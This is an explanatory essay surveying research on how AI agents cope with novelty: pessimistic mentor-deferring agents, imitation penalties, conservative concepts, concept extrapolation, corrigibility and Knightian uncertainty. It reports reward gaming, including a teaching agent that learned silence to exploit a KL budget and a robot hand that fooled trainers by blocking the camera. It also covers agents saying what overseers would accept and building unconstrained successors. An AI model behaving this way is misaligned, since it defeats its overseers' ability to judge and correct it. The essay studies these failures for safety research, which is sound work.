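A more serious difficulty is that L appears in both results. The limit on deferrals grows in proportion to L, and the L needed for protection doubles with every extra bit in the description of the event. L = 999 protects only against events for which K(E) + C is less than ten bits, too few to describe almost anything. For an event that needs 100 bits, L has to be about 10^30, which raises the limit on deferrals to roughly 10^35 steps. The agent might defer far less often than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee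 this. For a catastrophe of realistic complexity, the proofs therefore give either strong protection or a useful limit on deferrals, but not both.

### How precedent loosens the guard

If a mentor opens the valve and nothing goes wrong, the agent can discard the model in which the first opening brings disaster. It can't discard models in which disaster comes at the second opening, or the thirty-eighth. Those models take longer to describe because they contain the number, so the agent gives them less weight. Its caution therefore weakens as precedents accumulate. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent can cause the n-th occurrence of E only if

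n × log²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K(E)−C)

with logarithms to base 2. Suppose the right-hand side is 1,024. The left-hand side is 1,019 when n is 37 and 1,061 when n is 38, so the earliest occurrence the agent could cause is the 38th. An L that is only just large enough to stop the agent from being first gives no protection against its being second. To extend the guard to the millionth occurrence, L would have to be about 400 million times larger.

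Relying on precedent is reasonable as long as the occurrences are alike. Over a very long service they may differ, though nobody has studied this for the Golden Handcuffs agent. Suppose mentors open a valve 40 times in the plant's first decade, and the pipe behind it has corroded by the eightieth year. The 40 precedents still count in favour of opening the valve. "Opening the valve while the pipe is corroded" is a separate event without a precedent, but it takes more bits to describe, so protection against it requires a larger L. The agent's history must also contain some sign of the corrosion.

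### Limits of the Golden Handcuffs design

The agent is uncomputable because it weighs every possible program. Cohen and Hutter's version can be restricted to events that a computer can recognise quickly, but it would still be extremely slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which seem to favour simple explanations, could approximate the design. They have not tested it, and say experiments are needed to find out whether any setting of L is both safe and useful.

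The design also prevents the agent from doing harmless things that have never been done before, because the agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad. If no mentor can achieve something, and a short enough program can recognise that achievement, the agent will not achieve it either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe.

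Both safety theorems concern only who takes the last step. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. The agent learns to favour heads, and however pessimistic it is, an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices are not those of a fair coin. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the choice that first takes the observer past 99% will almost certainly be the mentor's, even though the agent made most of the earlier ones. With a real catastrophe, a mentor might likewise take over a situation that the agent had made dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that mentors inherit the consequences of earlier actions, and that more study is needed on whether they can stay safe in such circumstances. In a forum post, Cohen points out that for any event E, "taking an action that will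 eventually cause E" is an event too, so a theorem could cover it, but it may be much harder to recognise than E.

Finally, the agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor. Building the first successor would be unprecedented, so a large enough L should prevent it. But an AI that served for centuries would probably see its mentors build or replace many AI systems, and each instance would be a precedent.

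### Learning from a mentor which actions are safe

Vanessa Kosoy's *delegative learning* applies a similar caution to hypotheses about the mentor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each pairing a possible environment with a possible mentor, and drops any whose probability falls below a cut-off. It takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates the choice to the mentor. The mentor has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability.

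A mentor like this can be far from optimal. Kosoy gives an example in the discussion of an earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). One action leads into a permanent trap, one earns 0 and one earns 1. The agent can't see its rewards and doesn't know which action is which. The mentor almost never takes the first action, but takes the second nearly as often as the third, and so earns only about half of what is possible. If the agent plans over t rounds, it delegates on the order of t^(2/3) of them, or about 10,000 in a million. It then repeats the mentor's most frequent choice and earns nearly the maximum.

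That essay required the mentor's most likely action to be the best one. Kosoy relaxed this requirement in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), where the agent can see the rewards. In the 2019 paper, the bound on the number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long raises the bound only tenfold. The bound grows much more slowly than those in the similarity-based guarantees, but it requires a finite list of hypotheses and a finite number of states. The designers must also choose the horizon in advance, as with the similarity-based algorithm.

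The 2017 essay also covers the case where the mentor becomes corrupt, for instance because someone manipulates or replaces the operator or sabotages the communication channel. The guarantee still holds if the mentor avoids corruption as carefully as it would if the worst possible policy would follow. Kosoy calls this assumption "much too strong", because by then the agent might have learned enough to detect the corruption and carry on without the mentor.

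### Why imitating people is weaker protection

A more practical way to keep an AI close to safe behaviour is to train a model to predict what people would do, then penalise the AI for departing from that model. Developers commonly do this when they train language models to earn rewards. They measure the departure by the *KL divergence*, which is roughly how much evidence the AI's actions give, on average, that they came from the AI and not from the predictive model. The AI receives a large penalty for taking an action to which the predictive model assigns almost no probability.

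Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gives little protection in novel situations if the predictive model is an ideal Bayesian one. One hypothesis about people might match their real behaviour until some event E occurs, and then predict that they do whatever earns the AI the most reward. No data from before E can count against this hypothesis, so a careful predictor must give it some probability, and an AI that seeks reward can exploit that. The proof resembles the one for the pessimistic agent, except that the rival model made that agent avoid E, whereas this AI can wait for E and then do whatever earns the most reward.

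The penalty depends on how long the hypothesis takes to describe. If the addition takes 20 bits, the predictor gives the hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the true one. The AI incurs a one-off penalty of at most about 14 *nats*, the usual unit for KL divergence, and may then behave this way for as long as it runs. To prevent this behavior, a limit on total divergence would have to be lower than that penalty, even if the people in the training data would never behave this way.

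More training data helps very little. The simplest remaining novelties become more complex as data is added, but Cohen and colleagues prove that their complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The result also matters for the Golden Handcuffs agent over a long service, because only a limited number of moments can be novel enough to guarantee a mentor, but there is no computable deadline for the last one.

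In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained an AI to play a teacher chatting with a student, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An unmodified copy of Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the predictive model. The AI could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by up to 20 nats over the whole conversation. It learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either, which the automatic scorer rated as neutral, giving the AI half the maximum reward. Nearly all of the divergence came at the start, because once the silence had begun, Mixtral itself predicted more of it.

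With a budget of 10 nats, the AI managed this only some of the time. Even so, GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated unmodified Mixtral's teaching better in 85% of comparisons. A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't make silence less frequent, and at the larger budget they made it more frequent. The experiment supports the claim that an AI can exploit simple behaviours that its predictive model fails to rule out. It doesn't test whether the most rewarding policies are usually simple, which the full argument also requires.

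Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives. Suppose one hypothesis puts the probability that a human driver would brake at 90% and swerve at 10%, and another puts them at 60% and 40%. The imitator brakes with 60% probability, swerves with 10%, and asks for help with the remaining 30%. If the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely a person is to do something. An AI kept close to it is then at least as close to the real person, and can't do anything the person would never do.

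The imitator's requests also become rarer. The cubes of its probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite number over all time, but the total number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, an imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem while asking about 2,000 questions in a million steps and 63,000 in a billion.

Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the imitator's leading hypotheses. They hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the important explanations of how people behave.

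## Avoiding the need to ask: ordinary plans and extended concepts

Pessimistic agents avoid being the first to cause anything. Two less formal proposals are meant to reduce the need for questions in other ways. One keeps the AI to ordinary goals and methods, so it rarely creates a strange situation itself. The other has the AI extend its concepts to new cases, so it can often work out what people would want without asking. Both rest more on argument than on proof or experiment.

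### Ordinary ends

A *conservative concept* is a simple rule that admits as few things as possible, so whatever it admits closely resembles the known examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a website about AI alignment, illustrates this with a guessing game. The player is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a set of numbers, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", but it also admits −1 and 9^999, which are very unlike the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits too and admits only nine numbers. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and admits seven. A rule that admitted only the four known examples would be the most cautious, but it isn't simple and would never apply to anything new.

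The article applies this to an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. An AI that learned the simplest rule for smiles might turn all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces, because it could make far more of these than real smiles. A conservative concept might include only smiles on actual human heads experiencing pleasure, which is much closer to what people want from an AI, though still not the same.

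The approach looks more useful for a limited task, such as making a burrito that is safe to eat. With an ordinary classifier, the designers would have to think of every poison. If they labelled a burrito containing botulinum toxin as bad, the AI might still use ricin, and if they labelled ricin too, it might use radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, they can mostly show the AI good burritos, none of which is poisonous. The concept has to apply to the burritos themselves and not to pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. It therefore works only as well as the AI's model of what the burritos contain. If that model doesn't represent some contaminant, the concept won't exclude it, however conservative it is.

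### Ordinary means

*Conservative planning* applies the same preference to the steps of a plan. To make a burrito, the AI would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building nanomachines to assemble it. If it had watched human players walk across a room to move a box, it would walk too, even if it could fly. This is meant as a second line of defence. If a flaw in some other safety measure allowed a plan to turn all available matter into pink cars, that plan would include steps like taking stars apart, which no familiar plan contains.

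Familiar methods can still be bad. In the smile example, Arbital lists giving people heroin as something a conservative planner might do, because heroin, unlike a newly invented drug, already makes people smile.

An unusual plan may be better in other respects. If a nanomachine could make the burrito with fewer side effects, the AI could mark that step as unusual and ask the user to check it. The AI would still ask questions, but about strange steps in its own plans rather than every strange thing it saw.

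The article also warns that a powerful AI might find something dangerous that technically counts as conservative. One possible remedy is to treat an option as exceptional if it is the only conservative option with some special property the AI is looking for. But then every event the AI plans might count as exceptional, because the AI planned it.

### Whether the learner can supply the caution

Paul Christiano (2016), a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied on Arbital that designers may not need to work on conservative concepts. He felt "hopeless" about an AI extending the concept of a burrito from examples in the way its designers intended. But the designers could instead define a burrito as anything that a particular judge with enough time would accept, and reward the AI on that basis. An AI able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then earn high rewards by making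 things that fit it. Doubtful burritos would risk rejection, so ordinary learning would make the AI cautious.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the MIRI agenda on inductive ambiguity, asked whether this assumed a judge that the AI couldn't tamper with and that knew about every poison. Generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed to him much simpler than defining an ideal judge. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI. A judge that examined 1% of the burritos could use 50 times as much computing power on each one as the AI had, while increasing the total computation by only half. He was unsure this would be enough, and said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

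A judge who examines 1% of the burritos also never sees the other 99%, which is a serious problem when one mistake could be a catastrophe.

### Keeping people's preferences meaningful

In *Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner argues that people have no single set of true values for an AI to discover. Inferring a person's preferences requires choosing a way to model that person, and several models may fit the person's behaviour equally well. In very strange situations these models give conflicting answers, and no hidden fact determines which is right. Steiner concludes that the idea of human preferences stops working in such situations, and that they contain no wonderful world beyond our present understanding. He therefore thinks an AI should avoid pushing the whole world into them.

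Proposals that limit an AI's side effects or its power fit this aim. Steiner admits that they could have serious drawbacks if people want very large changes, such as "renovations to the galaxy". He also points out that human supervision protects only partly, because the supervisors would have to notice that the AI was undermining their ability to choose, and they can miss simpler things. In one experiment, people training a robot hand to pick up a ball mistakenly thought it had succeeded when it had only moved between the ball and the camera.

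### Ordinary as of when?

Neither Arbital's article nor Steiner's essay discusses what would happen over centuries, but their examples can be extended. Conservative planning reduces only the novelty that the AI would otherwise cause. People will still invent things, and natural events will also bring novelty. For example, a hospital AI that refuses to design new drugs could still face a new virus, against which every familiar treatment has unknown effects.

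The designers would also have to decide which period counts as ordinary. An AI that took its idea of ordinary medicine from 1800 would bleed its patients and ask for permission before using an anaesthetic. If the definition never changed, the AI would have to flag more and more of its steps, and some steps it didn't flag would be ones that doctors had since found harmful. Regular updates would prevent this, but the definition would then come to include whatever AI systems had already made common. A long series of changes, each ordinary by the standards of the last, could produce almost any outcome. The same problem applies to thresholds for asking.

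Steiner's test doesn't need a date, because it checks whether the models of people's preferences agree now. But slow change might pass the test at every stage. People who grow up with a technology usually have definite preferences about it, even if their great-grandparents would have had no idea what to think. The test could stop an AI from suddenly creating a world that people can't judge, but still allow it to bring about the same world over several generations.

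### When the parts of a concept separate

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, expects the world to change and wants the AI's concepts to change with it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together, so it hardly mattered which one the definition mentioned. Then surgeons learned to replace hearts. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for causing several deaths. Most definitions now refer to the brain, and they will have to change again if medicine learns to rebuild brains.

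Armstrong calls this *model splintering*. Features that used to occur together separate, and a concept that relied on their connection no longer has a clear meaning. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues think splintering can affect any concept outside mathematics, and note that parliaments and dictionary editors spend much of their time extending concepts in this way.

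In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong describes a toy formalism. A world-model consists of features and the probabilities of their possible values. To move to a new model, the AI translates the old features into the new ones and checks whether the probabilities still match. For example, the old model might be the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, and the new one might describe the gas as atoms bouncing around. If the atoms are all of one kind, averaging over them can recover the gas law. If there are several kinds, the law may be only approximately right. Armstrong isn't sure the formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking.

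His example with pictures shows how a goal can splinter. An AI earns rewards for pictures of smiling people. In training, every smiling picture has the word "happy" written on it and every other picture has "sad". Let f be 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 for "happy" and 0 for "sad". Since f = t in all the training pictures, the AI can't tell whether its reward is f, t or a mixture such as

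w × f + (1 − w) × t

for any weight w between 0 and 1. Later the AI learns to change the text. An unsmiling picture labelled "happy" is worth 0 under the first rule, 1 under the second and 1 − w under the mixture. On noticing that the features can separate, the AI should generate several candidates for what its reward could mean, then find a way to decide between them.

There are far too many candidates to consider them all, but Armstrong found that new data, even without labels, can help narrow them down. Suppose each training image shows a handwritten 0 above another 0, or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a classifier could use any single curve of either digit. If it later sees many images of a 0 above a 1, the sensible candidates are "go by the upper digit" and "go by the lower digit". If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't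 match, other candidates make more sense. The AI therefore learns which features no longer go together, but only after it has seen some examples of the new conditions.

### Choosing between the candidates

The AI can ask a person to choose, but Armstrong calls this a "practical stopgap for current systems". The AI could also look for an option that does reasonably well under every candidate, for instance by choosing the one whose scores have the highest sum of logarithms. Suppose one plan scores 0.99 under one candidate and 0.05 under the other, and a second plan scores 0.5 under both. The first plan has the higher average, but the second has the higher sum of logarithms because the score of 0.05 greatly lowers the first plan's sum.

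*Reward Splintering for AI Design* describes an AI that checks in with people at first and continues on its own once they can no longer guide it. It would extend their values using their *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what their values should be like, for example that they should be consistent, simple or respectful of individuals. Over a long service, it would eventually handle the hardest cases without a mentor.

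Armstrong thinks that people have sometimes extended values successfully over long periods. One of his favourite examples is the extension of "all men are created equal", from the American Declaration of Independence, to votes for women. This was a real extension, but it took more than a century of political conflict, and people judge it a success by present standards. An AI that had asked American lawmakers in 1790 whether equality included votes for women would probably have been told that it did not, and a compromise between the candidate extensions of the time might not have done much better.

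### A test in CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on the game in which agents run past the coin to the right-hand wall. When the coin was placed at random, an ordinary agent collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so the agent probably got most of its coins by accident.

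The new agent first explored 50 of the changed levels without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm compared what the agent saw there with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two collected the coin in 65.42% of levels. In another version, a person chose between two pictures, one for each goal, and the agent then trained on the chosen goal. This raised the figure to 71.70%, so about half of the total improvement over the ordinary agent required only one human answer, and the other half required none.

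A single question brought a large gain, but the task was easy for this method. The researchers knew in advance which two goals had been indistinguishable in training, and the agent could safely explore the new levels before it had to perform in them. Even so, it missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

### The right extension may be missing

Armstrong thinks choosing between candidate extensions of a concept is easier than making sure the right one is among them. If an AI is hesitating between videos of happy people and actual happy people, he says, most of the problem is already solved.

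Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied two leading methods for generating candidates. Both train several classifiers that fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data. In one experiment, every training image combined a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck, so a classifier could use either the digit or the vehicle. One method looks for a second rule that contradicts the first on every unlabelled image, and works best if the training pairing never occurs in those images. The other looks for a rule that is independent of the first, and works best if the training pairing occurs in half of them. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the proportion differed from the best one.

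In standard image tests, using the second-best network and initial training instead of the best lowered scores by up to another 20 points. Generating more than two candidates didn't help meaningfully. Benoit and colleagues assumed that somebody would always pick the best candidate available, so better choices couldn't have prevented these losses. The results concern small image classifiers, and methods may have improved since. But designers preparing an AI for the next century would have particular trouble with the first problem, because they can't know how often the features will separate.

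*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a newer remedy for wrongly extended goals. It assumes that developers can train the agent in situations where the intended goal differs from the wrong one, and can reliably reward the intended goal there. For the old definition of death, they would have needed to train an AI on transplant surgery before surgeons could perform it. Simulators can generate a very wide range of situations, but someone still has to know what the goal means in each.

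In the AXRP interview, Filan raised the opposite problem, that bad candidates are always available. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, grows to a new length almost every day, so an AI could always suppose that people's wishes will reverse when it reaches a certain length. The AI can't compromise between a wish and its exact opposite, since averaging them gives zero. Armstrong agreed that splintering is "constantly happening", but argued that the AI should give little weight to a reversal that has no support in people's behaviour or meta-preferences. He compared this to the ordinary problem of inferring the future from the past.

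This answer seems fair for the blockchain, which clearly has nothing to do with most people's wishes, but it helps less when a new feature might matter. Armstrong says that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the boundary between humans and other animals is clear, and that this would have been harder if Neanderthals had survived. Later centuries could produce equally difficult cases.

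### Predicting what the overseer would want

Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) gives a reason to think that AI will get better at handling such cases as it becomes more capable. A *corrigible* agent helps people correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control of it. Christiano's version acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. The overseer wants it to turn off when they press the off button, so it turns off, without a special rule about buttons.

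The agent has to predict what the overseer would think of an action, which Christiano considers relatively easy. Recognising that people would object to a plan that works by deceiving them takes less ability than inventing the plan. More capable agents should therefore make fewer errors in these predictions, and should need to ask less often because they could predict more of the answers.

Christiano adds that small errors would tend to correct themselves. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of the overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would like it to have a better one, so it would try to build successors closer to what the overseer wants. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does no harm, instead of along a balance beam. If this is right, it would be a great advantage during a long period of service involving many generations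 of AI. The agent would also follow the preferences of whoever was overseeing it at the time, so nobody would have to decide which century counted as ordinary.

But Christiano notes that his discussion "mostly applies on the training distribution" and sets aside whether the predictor is reliable elsewhere. He proposes *adversarial training*, in which developers look for situations that make the agent fail and train it on them. He also grants that learned corrigibility does not by itself protect against reliability failures. Over centuries, regular retraining could help if people could still judge the new cases.

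Yudkowsky also objects that an AI might appear corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the same principle with greater intelligence. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons and would not be a separate principle for it to reconsider.

Predicting the overseer better also doesn't guarantee honesty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Its developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, so they can't check those answers directly. An honest agent would report its own best guess, while another agent might report whatever the developers would judge to be true. If all the developers' judgements in training are correct, the two agents can give identical answers. If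 an instrument later jams and only the AI realises it, the honest agent would allow for the fault, while the other would report what the developers would conclude from the false reading.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee that the agent is honest, even if the feedback is perfect. Their proof covers agents that act optimally under every distribution shift, so making agents more capable would not provide that guarantee. An agent that predicted its overseer perfectly might use that ability to say what the overseer would accept. The theorem doesn't show how often training would go wrong, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings.

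In 2017, Christiano said his view of corrigibility was an important part of his overall optimism about alignment. In November 2026, he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He expects better grading of AI systems' work to help for the next few generations of models, and hopes that AI systems will then find a solution themselves.

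## The view that some novelty cannot be given a probability

Some economists and AI researchers think a long future will contain developments whose chance of harm no one can estimate on a sound basis. An AI could still produce a number for such a development, but comparing it with the AI's threshold for asking humans for help would not help the AI decide whether to ask.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

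The economist Frank Knight named this kind of uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which describes three ways to arrive at a probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the symmetry of a perfect die. Insurers estimate the chance of a fire by counting how often similar buildings burn. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar cases to count, and has to rely on judgement. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. Businesses can plan for risk. A champagne maker, for example, loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and can treat the loss as a fixed cost.

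Knight accepted that people put numbers on uncertain matters. The manufacturer in his example estimates both the outcome and how far to trust that estimate. Knight also thought the difference was one of degree, since nothing is absolutely unique. One could look at other factory extensions, or at how often the manufacturer had been right about other things. An AI's record of good estimates might also give some reason to trust its next one, though the record would be misleading if new cases were harder than old ones.

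In Knight's examples, people know what could happen. Roy and Zeckhauser, in *The anatomy of ignorance*, use "ignorance" for situations in which people don't know some of the possible outcomes. They distinguish primary ignorance, where people don't realise that they are missing anything, from recognised ignorance, where people know that something important may happen but can't say what. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies a similar distinction to advanced AI, and argues that many of its possible harms are ones nobody has yet imagined. An AI would have to be in recognised ignorance to ask for help, because in primary ignorance it would see no reason to ask.

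### What reinforcement learning leaves out

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025), Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues argue that machine learning largely ignores such uncertainty. They focus on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act in ways that earn rewards. Its standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, is an environment that responds to each action according to probabilities that never change, though the agent may not know them. Researchers have relaxed this model in many ways, such as letting the probabilities vary within a range or training the agent on a family of tasks, but somebody still has to specify the range or family in advance.

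*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes games that break this assumption. In the middle of a chess game, the rook might start to move like a bishop. An agent that had learned backgammon might have to use the remaining pieces to play draughts, which it had never seen. Such an agent does not know which game it is playing or which games are possible.

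Lehman and colleagues also call reinforcement learning "time-blind", by which they mean four things:

- It usually assumes that the world in which people use the agent is the same as the training world and stays that way.
- It usually discounts later rewards, so the agent is almost indifferent to distant consequences.
- It divides experience into separate episodes. A robot may wear out its motors to finish a task slightly faster, because the damage hardly matters before the episode ends.
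- It usually mixes old and recent experience together in training, so the agent can't learn from the history of its own mistakes as a person can.

Over centuries, discounting reduces the weight of a disaster to almost nothing. With one decision a day and a discount factor of 0.99, a disaster a year away counts about 2.6% as much as one today, and one a century away counts about 10^(−159) times as much.

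These criticisms apply less to the idealised agents with safety guarantees. Plaut and colleagues count all rewards equally, and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent considers worlds that change over time. But those agents are either impractical or uncomputable, and developers train real systems with the methods that Lehman and colleagues criticise. The failures they cite are from January 2025 or earlier, and some may no longer occur. They acknowledge that such failures are "a moving target" and that larger models trained on more data have been very successful. Their main claim is that increasing model size and data doesn't prepare a model for kinds of situation that nobody anticipated.

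Lehman and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. It then finds a new species whose measurements resemble those of edible mushrooms. An agent controlled by a neural network would probably extend the pattern and eat the mushroom, but a sensible forager would leave it alone. They add that detecting novelty isn't enough, because the right response depends on the situation. The agent could ask a human, but humans may not know yet whether the new mushroom is poisonous.

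### Coping without forecasts

Evolution works without estimates of probability, yet it has produced organisms that cope with situations their ancestors never met. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks, then spread rapidly and displaced native species.

Lehman and colleagues explain this by four features of evolution. It keeps producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive. Lineages whose bets fail die out, however long they had succeeded. Each new adaptation also creates unfamiliar conditions for other species, which tests them further. Finally, evolution can change any part of an organism, including how it learns. They call this strategy "diversify-and-filter" and contrast it with the "anticipate-and-train" approach of most machine learning.

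The filter works by extinction, which is a serious problem if the aim is to avoid catastrophe. Trilobites flourished for over 200 million years and then died out. Life as a whole survived, but that would not help someone who depended on trilobites. Developers also often give up diversity by running many copies of one model. Lehman and colleagues point out that hundreds of self-driving cars with the same software might all fail on the same day in the same rare weather.

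The immune system uses a similar strategy, but its failures do much less harm. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe how it produces semi-random variants and selects those that recognise an invader, even one that neither the individual nor any ancestor has met. An AI might likewise test many policies in small, reversible trials. This would help with novelty that first appears on a small scale, but not with a new danger that does irreparable harm the first time it occurs.

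Some precautions don't require forecasts or trials. Lehman and colleagues note that spare fuel lets an aeroplane handle many unexpected situations without the airline having to list them or estimate their chances.

### Observers that stop learning

Whether an AI can keep up with novelty depends partly on whether it continues to learn. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition that makes this precise. A system produces a sequence of things, which they call artifacts, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if it meets two conditions:

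- novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]
- learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning at any date will always later meet something harder to predict than what came before. Learnability means that an observer predicts any given artifact better after seeing more of the sequence.

A television showing random noise is learnable but doesn't stay novel, because the observer eventually learns how random it is. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the novelty may continue, but the observer learns nothing about the next channel from earlier ones. Knight's sceptical successors have their best case if the future resembles the television that keeps being switched, since more learning wouldn't help. If the future is open-ended as defined, learning helps, but only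 an AI that keeps learning benefits.

Even then, the definition allows an observer who keeps learning to do worse over time. For example, ℓ(t, T) = T² − t², with time in years, satisfies both conditions. An observer who stops learning in year 10 has an error of 21 in year 11 and 9,900 in year 100. An observer who updates every year also has an error of 21 in year 11, but only 199 in year 100. That is about a fiftieth of the first observer's error in year 100, but still more than nine times the updating observer's error in year 11.

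If a novelty detector used this error as its score, with a threshold of 200, the frozen version would flag everything from year 18 onwards, while the updated version would flag nothing until year 101. A real detector has a harder task, because it has to score a situation before the outcome reveals the error. A frozen detector may therefore make bad predictions with high confidence, as real ones sometimes do.

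Learnability also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues warn that people may become unable to follow what an open-ended AI produces. The AI would then no longer be open-ended for them, and they couldn't supervise it properly.

### One scan, three decisions

Suppose a hospital AI is about to scan a patient who has a new kind of implant. It can go ahead or ask a doctor. Asking takes 1 unit of the doctor's time, and seriously harming the patient is as bad as losing 1,000 units. If p is the probability that the scan causes serious harm, going ahead has an expected loss of 1,000 × p units, so the AI should ask when p is greater than one in a thousand.

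| How the AI treats the odds | Probability of harm | Expected cost of scanning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prior | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | Scan |
| A set of priors, judged by the worst | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | From 0.1 to 10 | Ask |
| No odds | None | None | The threshold gives no answer |

In the last case the designers need a separate rule. They could have the AI ask about every implant it doesn't recognise, or have it leave the patient unscanned, as the forager leaves the mushroom. Either rule might be sensible, but the designers can't derive it from the threshold.

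### The Bayesian reply

Many economists and statisticians would reject the last row. Milton Friedman considered Knight's distinction invalid, and wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". The AI has to do something about the implant, and scanning without asking amounts to acting as if p were below one in a thousand, so it might as well choose p carefully.

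Bayesians also have a formal argument. If someone's odds are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that look fair individually but together lose money whatever happens. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) replies that the argument fails if unforeseen events are possible. A rational person may then refuse to bet either for or against something, because an unforeseen event could make any bet costly. But the hospital AI can't always avoid taking a side, since leaving the patient unscanned may also do harm.

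A *universal prior*, like that of the Golden Handcuffs agent, gives some weight to every computable account of what the AI will observe. This addresses the objection that nobody can list all the possibilities, because nobody has to think of a new technology beforehand.

This reply is strong in principle, but shorter accounts get more weight, and an account's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the account in which the scan does harm takes 9 more bits to describe than the harmless one, and these are the only two accounts. The harmful account then gets 1/512 as much weight, so the probability of harm is about 0.2%, and the AI asks for help. In another language the difference might be 12 bits, which gives a probability of about 0.02%, and the AI scans. Enough relevant evidence would usually make the choice of language unimportant, but before the first scan there is no evidence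 to separate the two accounts.

No real AI can consider every program, either. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, so no practical list of hypotheses can include a complete description of the world. Like a KWIK learner, a Bayesian agent with an incomplete list can become confident in a wrong answer. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that Leonard Savage, whose work underlies modern Bayesian decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory beyond "small worlds" with known possibilities.

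### Acting on a set of probabilities

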